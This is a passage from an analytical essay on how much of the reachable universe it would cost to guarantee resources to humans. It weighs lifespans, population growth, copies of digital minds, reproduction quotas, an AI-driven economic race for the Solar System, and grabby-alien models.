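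Long before that limit, most people would die of something else. In rich countries, accidents kill very roughly one person in 2,000 each year. If aging and disease disappeared and nothing else changed, people would live for about 2,000 years on average, however much of the universe they owned. To have a good chance of living 100 trillion years, a person would need a yearly risk of death below one in 100 trillion. Backups might achieve this for uploads, but only if no war or software fault destroyed all the copies.

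People can also extend their lives as well by using less power as by owning more galaxies. Someone with one galaxy who uses a thousand watts lasts as long as someone with a thousand galaxies who uses a million watts. An upload running on 20 watts would last 50,000 times as long as a person using a million watts from the same stock of energy.

Probably no one needs to live that long to flourish. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play. At 342, she is so bored and cold that she refuses to take any more of the elixir that has kept her alive. Many people disagree with Williams, including those in Hornsey and colleagues' survey who wanted to live forever, but even they would presumably agree that someone who lived a million good years had flourished.

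Memory is a further difficulty. A brain's 100 terabytes, spread over 100 trillion years, would allow one byte per year, enough for a single letter. Anyone who lived that long with an ordinary brain would forget almost everything, including who they were at the start, and might not be the same person by the end. More storage would take little matter. A record of one terabyte per year would weigh 16 kilograms in the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. But a mind that could use all those memories would be very different from a human one.

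The comparison with stolen timber is therefore only partly convincing. The poor who freeze lose most of an ordinary life, while a person who dies after 4 × 10^30 years has had every good that fits in that time, including every good anyone has ever described. If they still want to go on, their death is bad for them, and they can fairly complain if someone else wasted the fuel. Still, every share runs out, and since one person's extra years take energy from somebody else's, only a single owner of everything could live as long as physics allows. The argument from lifespan gives a good reason to divide resources more equally and waste less, but it doesn't show that a million watts, or a star, is too little for a flourishing life.

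### One child a century

Duration needs few resources because energy use rises only in proportion to time, while a growing population compounds. If the reservation grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches a given total after

t = ln(total / starting power) / ln(1 + g) years.

If the reservation started at 8 × 10^15 watts and grew by 1% a year, it would take the Sun's whole output after about 2,500 years and need every reachable star after about 7,200. If nobody died, each person would need to have only one child every hundred years to produce that growth.

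| Growth of the reservation | Time until it needs the Sun's whole output | Time until it needs 4 × 10^20 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 25,000 years | 72,000 years |
| 1% a year | 2,500 years | 7,200 years |
| Doubling every year | 35 years | 104 years |
| Doubling every day | 35 days | 104 days |

People couldn't collect the energy on any of these schedules. In 7,200 years, light crosses only a small part of the Milky Way. Even if settlers left now at the speed of light, demand growing 1% a year would exceed all the starlight within their reach after roughly 4,500 years. Faster ships wouldn't help, because the volume that light can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that.

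A larger universe or more efficient use of energy would hardly help either. With a thousand times as many stars, growth at 1% a year could continue for another 700 years. Replacing the million watts with an upload's 20 watts would add about 1,100 years.

Population growth would have to be almost imperceptible to last as long as the settlement of space. Spacecraft need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within their range. For growth to continue that long, the population could increase by only about 2.4 billionths a year, which for 8 billion people is 19 additional people in the first year.

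Very long lives make family size a harder problem. Under a fixed reservation, births can only replace deaths. If accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, there would be room for 4 million births a year, compared with about 130 million today. If almost no one died, there would be room for almost no births. A civilization therefore could not give its members both 100 trillion years of life and the freedom to have as many children as they liked.

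### Copies

A human pregnancy takes nine months, and the child needs about twenty years of care before it can support anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software has neither delay. A program can copy itself exactly whenever there is hardware to run the copy, and the copy starts as an adult. They expect this to compress population changes that would take humans centuries into a fraction of a lifetime.

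If an upload and all its copies each made one new copy a day, they would outnumber the people alive today after 33 days. If everyone were promised a million watts, the copies could claim as much power as everybody alive today. In practice, the supply of hardware would limit the growth. But if the factories that build hardware doubled every year, as Forethought thinks possible, the power reserved for them could double every year too, and would reach the Sun's whole output within 35 years.

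Holding the total fixed and dividing it equally creates a different problem, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a universal basic income. As digital minds multiply, an equal payment falls until humans can't live on it. The million-watt reservation would reach that point after the population doubled 14 times, when each claimant would receive 61 watts, which is less than a human body uses but enough to run three uploads. Dividing the money according to how much good it does wouldn't help humans, because digital minds would get far more life from the same sum.

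They couldn't count on wages either. If producers keep making digital minds as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, wages fall towards those running costs, which may be too low to support a human or even an older digital mind. Owners would also have a reason to delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think the deleted minds might have an especially strong claim to assistance, since they died young when they could have lived for a very long time. In such a world, there would always be more claimants than any fixed fund could support.

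### Quotas and bonds

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this requires favouring humans over minds with equal or greater need, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. They recognize that limiting how fast humans reproduce today would violate reproductive liberty. To judge whether such limits are fair, they imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would probably respond by changing the law. If we would accept limits on our own reproduction then, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds that already have this ability.

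They suggest that a government could issue a limited number of permits to reproduce, or require parents, before creating children, to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs. They also suggest that anyone who makes a duplicate might have to share their vote with it.

Bonds protect everybody outside the family, because each new person's support comes from someone who has already received a share, but they don't protect the family's own later generations. Suppose a family line doubles in every generation and divides its power equally. A starting share of a million watts each would fall below 700 watts per person, the earlier estimate for a decent life with current technology, after 11 generations. Starting with a whole star each, it would take 79 generations, or about 2,400 years at 30 years per generation. After that, nobody in the family could provide the bond, and births would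 have to stop until someone died.

Quotas would limit numbers from the start and could give everyone the same chance to have a child, regardless of wealth. But they restrict people who could easily support more children, and somebody has to enforce them. Babies are much easier to count than programs, which an owner could run in secret on a computer orbiting a private star. An owner could evade a bond just as easily the same way, although hidden copies would get nothing from the guarantee unless they came forward to claim it.

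### Names, places and shares

A guarantee limited to the 8 billion people alive on a certain date needs a bounded amount of energy. A million watts each for 100 trillion years comes to 2 × 10^-7 of one star's energy. Extending the guarantee to all their descendants or copies would leave the total with no upper limit, because the recipients decide how many to create.

The first kind of promise can easily become the second when it is made to "humanity". *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the future of humanity as everything that develops from present civilization, and notes that many of its minds may never have been human. Reserving a million watts for each mind in that future could require any number of stars.

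Fixing the total avoids this. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the scenario, the tickets in the scenario's epilogue give each person, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. For 8 billion people, that would be 80% of the reachable universe, and having children or making copies couldn't increase it. A fixed share for humans, such as one ten-thousandth, wouldn't grow with the population either, but the amount per person would shrink. If the population grew by 1% a year, each person's part of that ten-thousandth would be less than a million watts after about 6,300 years.

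The terms also need to define what counts as one person and one year. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, the copies should share one allowance. Years are ambiguous for minds on fast hardware. If power rises in proportion to speed, a million watts could run an upload 50,000 times faster than a brain, so 100 trillion calendar years would feel like 5 × 10^18 years. Stating the guarantee in joules avoids having to choose between calendar years and experienced years.

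A guarantee can still include some people who don't exist yet. It could provide 8 billion places, each passing to a newborn when its holder died, or it could cover a fixed number of generations. If every couple had ten children and the guarantee stopped at grandchildren, it would cover 31 times as many people as are alive now. Supplying each of them with a million watts would use less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The great-grandchildren would depend on their parents, as children do today.

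## If the resources near Earth are worth more than the rest

Most of the shares so far are tiny because they come from dividing what people need by 4 × 10^20 stars. The total should be smaller for anyone who expects nearly all of those stars to stay out of reach or belong to somebody else, or who cares much less about distant galaxies than about Earth. A reservation that is a negligible share of the reachable universe could be a large share of that smaller total.

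### A civilization that never leaves the Solar System

If nobody ever settles another star, the only available starlight is the Sun's. Leaving Earth its sunlight takes 4.5 × 10^-10 of that light, and a million watts for every person takes 2 × 10^-11. Both shares are 4 × 10^20 times larger than they would be if all the reachable stars were available, but they are still below a billionth.

Rock is much scarcer. Earth has a mass of 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and Venus, Mars and Mercury together have 5.8 × 10^24. A civilization that leaves Earth intact gives up 51% of the mass of the rocky planets.

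Whether a civilization would need Earth's matter depends on what it wants to build. If it wanted only energy, it would not, because half of Mercury is enough for collectors around the entire Sun. Hopkins estimates in *The Long Run Geopolitics of Space Settlements* that the Solar System has enough material for rotating habitats with a million times Earth's land area. At the ten tonnes per square metre assumed earlier, these would take less than a third of Venus. But a civilization that wanted as much land as possible could build about 8 million times Earth's land area from the four rocky planets, and half of it would come from Earth. It would run out of rock long before it ran out of light, since the Sun could light more than a thousand times that area as brightly as it lights Earth.

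If Earth were left intact, the other three planets could provide enough land for 3 × 10^16 people at today's density. A population that grew by 1% a year would fill that land in about 1,500 years. Breaking up the Earth would double the supply, but the same growth would use up the extra land in only another 70 years.

The giant planets probably also have several dozen Earth masses of elements heavier than helium beneath their gas, and the Sun has about 4,700, but this matter is hard to get at.

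| Total | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The rocky planets | 51% |
| Elements heavier than helium in all the planets | 1–2% |
| Elements heavier than helium in the Sun | 0.02% |
| All the matter in the Solar System | 0.0003% |

Lifting the Sun's gas would take tens of millions of years of the Sun's energy output, while pulling the Earth apart would take about a week of it. So for anyone who wants rock, Earth's relevant share would be half for a very long time. Earth would probably still be the last rocky planet to be dismantled, because removing a kilogram of it takes about eight times as much energy as removing a kilogram of Mercury.

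Few writers defend the idea that expansion will end in the Solar System. Tolley, writing for Centauri Dreams, argues that starships would need an economy orders of magnitude larger than Earth's, but he thinks the Solar System is the place to build it. Hopkins expects most people to end up living in space and doesn't estimate how likely they are to stop at the Solar System. Launching probes to other galaxies takes only hours of a Dyson swarm's energy output, so a civilization with enough industry to run short of rock would have ample energy to leave.

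For this scenario to hold, everyone in the civilization would have to decide never to settle other stars, because a single group that left and settled one would make it false. A treaty might achieve this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. However, that proposal aims to keep options open until people have thought harder about them, while this scenario requires a permanent ban.

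### An economy that is still small

The shares also apply only once a civilization has built its swarm or launched its probes. Until then, the share should be measured against the economy people already have, and giving everybody a good life could take most of it.

In *Open Thread 415*, Scott Alexander explains the calculation behind his essay about moons. If the economy grows by a factor of G, giving everyone today's average standard of living takes 1/G of the larger economy. That is 1% after hundredfold growth, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, and 0.0001% after millionfold growth, which he associates with settling the Solar System. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the world to redistribute the 0.0001% to 1% needed.

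The same division works for other living standards. The table assumes that energy use grows at the same rate as the economy and that the population stays at 8 billion.

| Size of the economy, compared with today | Decent living for everyone | Today's average for everyone | A million watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 40% | 100% | 440 times the total |
| 10 times | 4% | 10% | 44 times the total |
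| 100 times | 0.4% | 1% | 4.4 times the total |
| 1,000 times | 0.04% | 0.1% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.00004% | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

Giving every person a million watts is impossible today, and would take almost half the energy of an economy a thousand times as large. The world already produces enough energy to give everyone a decent life, but doing so would take 40% of it, which is far more than the rich have ever given to the poor.

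How long the early rows last depends on how fast the economy grows. At 2% a year, it would take about 230 years to grow a hundredfold and 700 to grow a millionfold. If it doubled every year, these would take 7 and 20 years. If Americans kept redistributing 27% of their income, the amount redistributed would equal all of today's income once the economy had grown 3.7-fold, which would take 66 years at 2% growth or two years if the economy doubled annually.

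Redistribution across borders is a bigger problem. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. At that rate, they would have to become more than 300 times as rich before their aid equalled their present income. A country whose workers had lost their jobs to machines owned abroad might wait a long time to receive its 1%.

Alexander accepts that people in the industries AI affects first might have "a very bad time" before the economy has grown a hundredfold. He would not call them a permanent underclass, because their hardship would end, but he thinks there could be very many of them and that their savings could run out first. The reservation takes the largest share in this early period, when people first need it.

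Some costs may also never shrink to 1/G. Keeping people as well off as they are now includes keeping them in their homes, and the supply of land near those homes is fixed. Suppose a tenth of today's spending pays for land, and rents rise as fast as the economy because much richer people are bidding for the same places. After hundredfold growth, keeping everyone as well off as they are now would take almost 11% of the economy instead of 1%. After millionfold growth, it would still take 10%. People who owned their land outright would avoid this, as long as nobody could tax or buy them out of it.

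People disagree about whether such growth is coming. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the sceptical side points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life while American growth stayed close to 2% a year for over a century. The other side replies that none of those inventions could replace human labour in general, and that growth models predict a large acceleration from one that could. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence is unwarranted.

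Slow growth would not necessarily mean disaster. Alexander argues that without an extraordinary AI boom, human labour won't be obsolete, and people can go on earning a living. The danger is that machines take over most paid work years before they make the economy much larger, and governments aren't willing to redistribute much more than 1% in the early years.

### A race for the Solar System

A month spent keeping Earth livable loses about 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe if everybody waits. A country that waited alone while its rivals kept building could lose far more.

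Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how an early lead might become permanent without a war. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep their relative sizes. But once machines can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. The essay models this as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t),

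where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate is proportional to output. A country with twice its rival's output grows twice as fast, and the gap keeps widening.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. To outgrow the others, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%.

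Copying is a more serious obstacle, because a leader has to invent things that followers can take apart or steal. No single country has most of the world's factories, either. An American AI company would earn more by advising German factories than by ignoring them, and the new robots would then be in Germany. Forethought thinks a leader could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, and is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

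Claiming resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A country with 90% of world output thanks to better technology would eventually run out of things to invent, and the others would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the Solar System by then, they would never catch up. A country that claimed the whole Solar System would have over 99.9% of available resources and could plausibly decide who got other star systems.

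The danger for a considerate country can be put in numbers. Take two equal powers whose industries double at the same speed, and let one of them pause for a while to protect the Earth. Its rival then leads by a factor of

2^(length of pause / doubling time).

The table assumes a one-month pause. The last column also assumes that the two powers later divide the Solar System in proportion to their industries.

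| Doubling time | Rival's lead | Part left for the country that paused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 48.6% |
| 6.5 months (Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm) | 1.11 times | 47.3% |
| 1 month | 2 times | 33% |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 times | 18% |

Even in the mildest case, the country loses 1.4% of the Solar System, and presumably 1.4% of whatever the two powers settle later. If the leader takes everything, a pause that lowers the country's chance of winning by one percentage point would reduce what it gets, on average, by 1% of the reachable universe. That is nearly 700 million times as much as a month of cosmic expansion puts out of reach.

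This is the best reason to doubt that a powerful actor would find it easy to spare the Earth, but it is weaker for an actor who doesn't care which country wins the race. Some country gets the galaxies either way, so that actor would count only the lost month. The argument also fails if ruining the Earth brings no head start, which may well be the case when industry can grow as fast in space as on Earth.

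An agreement binding every serious competitor would remove most of the loss. If both powers paused for the same month, neither would gain on the other, and each would lose only its 1.5 × 10^-11. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests "if-then" agreements that take effect once a threshold is passed, such as a space economy equal to 1% of Earth's. A country might sign one now because it thinks the threshold will never be reached.

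Keeping the agreement would be a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats. Cooperation is easier when cheating is detected quickly. Power stations, chip factories and rocket launches are visible, so rules about them should be easier to check than rules about software. The faster industry doubles, the faster inspectors must work. A month of undetected cheating would gain a country 6% if industry doubled yearly, but would make its industry more than four times as large as its rival's if industry doubled every two weeks.

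Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a stronger arrangement, in which both countries build their military and police AI to uphold the treaty and can inspect each other's systems to verify this. Such a treaty could last indefinitely. Both sides would have something to gain, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize to an 80% chance of all of it. Coalitions have another reason for restraint. If 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from then shutting out the other 25. Forethought doubts that this risk would deter a single country, whose government could prevent such a split.

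Forethought says it holds its conclusions lightly. It thinks a winner-takes-all race in space is plausible but unsettled, and an economy with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the Solar System. A single company could conceivably outgrow everyone else. If it started with a trillion dollars of equipment against the world's 400 trillion, it would need to double its stock every month for nine months, but Forethought expects doubling to take about a year at first. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is much more confident. They think even a small nation could do so with a head start of some years, or perhaps months, because AIs doing the research wouldn't leak secrets as people do, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

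### Neighbours in other galaxies

Other civilizations may already own much of the space that humans could otherwise reach. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which spread in every direction at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they take and stop only where they meet one another.

They start by asking why humans seem to have arrived so early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long, so most opportunities for life seem to lie in the future. Evolution also appears to have needed several very unlikely steps. If there are n of these, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. On this reasoning, more than 99% of advanced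 life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three of these steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Grabby civilizations would explain this because once they have filled the universe, nobody new can arise in empty space and see a sky unaltered by other civilizations. Anyone who does see such a sky must therefore have arisen early.

Hanson and his co-authors need three numbers to fit the model. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. If e steps took place during the 5.4 billion years in which Earth can support life, the average gap between them should be 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 steps, while complex life has 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 4. They use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible. They estimate how often grabby civilizations arise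 by assuming that the present is a typical time for one to begin.

The third number is how fast grabby civilizations expand, and the evidence for it is that astronomers see none of them. By now, they should control 40–50% of the universe. If they spread slowly, many of their regions would look far larger than the full Moon from Earth. If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so in most places where people could have seen them coming, they have already arrived and left no one to observe them.

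From these numbers, Hanson and colleagues predict that each grabby civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that ours would meet another in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density they use, Ord's affectable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies. One civilization's share is therefore between three millionths and eight ten-thousandths of it, which reduces the number of stars available from 4 × 10^20 to between 10^15 and 3 × 10^17.

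| Reservation | No neighbours | 3 × 10^17 stars | 10^15 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million watts each | 5 × 10^-32 | 7 × 10^-29 | 2 × 10^-26 |
| Earth's sunlight | 1.1 × 10^-30 | 1.4 × 10^-27 | 4 × 10^-25 |
| A star each | 2 × 10^-11 | 3 × 10^-8 | 8 × 10^-6 |
| 5 million stars each | 0.01% | 13% | 40 times the total |

Neighbouring civilisations would rule out the most lavish promises but barely affect the modest ones. There would be at best one galaxy for every 270 people and at worst one for every 80,000. Even in the worst case, with 10^15 stars, giving everybody a star would take less than a hundred-thousandth of them. The number of stars could be lower, because Hanson and colleagues put the average galaxy at only about 100 million stars. A hundred thousand such galaxies would have 10^13 stars, and giving everybody one would take 0.08% of them.

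Neighbours would also increase the loss from waiting. If both sides expand at the same speed, a year's delay moves the eventual border half a year's travel closer to home. If they meet in 200 million to 2 billion years, that delay loses 0.7 to 7 billionths of the final territory, which is 4 to 40 times the share that would be lost to cosmic expansion. A month's delay would still lose less than a billionth.

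Nobody in this debate offers firm odds that humans would lose nearly everything to aliens. The closest thing to an estimate is in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which gives a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. The chance of losing nearly everything to them is probably no higher than that, because they might arrive so late that humans could take most of the territory first.

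The model would be wrong if small, long-lived stars turned out to be unsuitable for advanced life and evolution needed few hard steps, because humans would then not be early and the model would have nothing to explain. It would also be wrong if life like ours were extraordinarily rare. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that the empty sky surprises people because they are overconfident. They multiply a single best guess for each factor, such as how often life begins, and get many civilizations. An even chance of 200 civilizations or none averages 100, but someone who held that view should not be shocked to find none.

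The sky might look empty even if other civilizations are expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without leaving marks that telescopes can detect, so seeing no frontier is weaker evidence that none exists. Hanson and colleagues also allow that grabby civilizations might change their surroundings only slightly. In that case, these civilizations may spread more slowly than the model assumes, and astronomers might find their borders as long, faint arcs across the sky. Slower expansion would leave each civilization, including ours, with fewer galaxies. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* repeats the calculation under several competing rules for what people should infer from their own existence. Philosophers disagree about those rules, so more telescope data might not settle the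 question.

### Caring more about what is close

Someone could accept that all 4 × 10^20 stars are available and still not want them much. Many people care more about their own town than about a distant country, and it would be odd if they cared as much about a galaxy they will never see.

The value share of a reservation then has to include what it protects. Suppose a person gives weight e to the survival of the living Earth and 1 − e to everything else, and that sparing the Earth gives up a share s of everything else. Sparing it is worthwhile for them if

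e > s × (1 − e).

Greenblatt and Christiano put s at no more than about a billionth, even with the delay. Anyone who gives Earth a weight above one billionth therefore gains more than they lose by reserving it. For a person who gives it half, destroying the Earth would sacrifice half of all they value to enlarge the other half by a billionth. It makes little sense to ask how little such a person gives up, because reserving Earth is the first thing they would use resources for.

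The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended an attitude of this kind. He argued that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing, such as an old college or a forest, even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. The thing is worth keeping for itself, and not only for the amount of value it contains. On this view, a better planet elsewhere would not make up for losing Earth.

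Attachment to Earth also creates competition for it, which weakens Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's case for generosity. If digital minds and later generations cared about Earth's history as much as people alive today do, reserving the planet for existing humans would deprive everyone else of something they couldn't get anywhere but Earth. For them, the value share could be as large as e. Shared access would help, since many minds can visit or study a place that only a few live in, but it wouldn't satisfy two groups who each wanted to live in Venice.

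Nearness can also matter for practical reasons, because a shared culture needs conversation. Cosmic expansion will eventually cut us off from everything outside the Local Group, which Ord counts as the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, but conversation within a lifetime is possible only over much shorter distances. Someone who wanted a reply within 80 years could only message places within 40 light years, a region that contains about a thousand stars.

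Impatience has much the same effect. If a person values everything 1% less for each year they must wait for it, a star 100 light years away is worth little more than a third as much as one here. The number of stars that count, after this discount, is

8πρ / r³,

where ρ is the density of stars, about 0.004 per cubic light year near the Sun, and r is the discount rate. At 1% a year, the whole universe is worth about as much as 100,000 stars next door. The table counts every star as being as bright as the Sun.

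| What counts | Stars | A million watts each | A star each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places that can answer within 80 years | 1,000 | 2 × 10^-14 | one star for every 8 million people |
| Everything, discounted at 1% a year | 100,000 | 2 × 10^-16 | one star for every 80,000 people |
| The Milky Way | 10^11 | 2 × 10^-22 | 8% |
| The Local Group | about 3 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^-23 | about 3% |

A million watts per person is still a tiny share in every row of the table, but a star per person is not. The main effect of impatience is to increase the loss from delay. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year loses 0.08% of the total value by waiting a month to protect the Earth, about 50 million times the share that a patient person loses.

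Unlike the other scenarios, this one is already partly true. Americans redistribute 25% of income through government, mostly to one another, while rich countries send 0.3% abroad, which suggests that people give nearness a lot of weight. Nobody knows how much influence people who favor what is near will have over the far future, or whether they would keep their preferences after centuries of reflection. The preference for Earth itself would lose its force if people came to accept copies of it.
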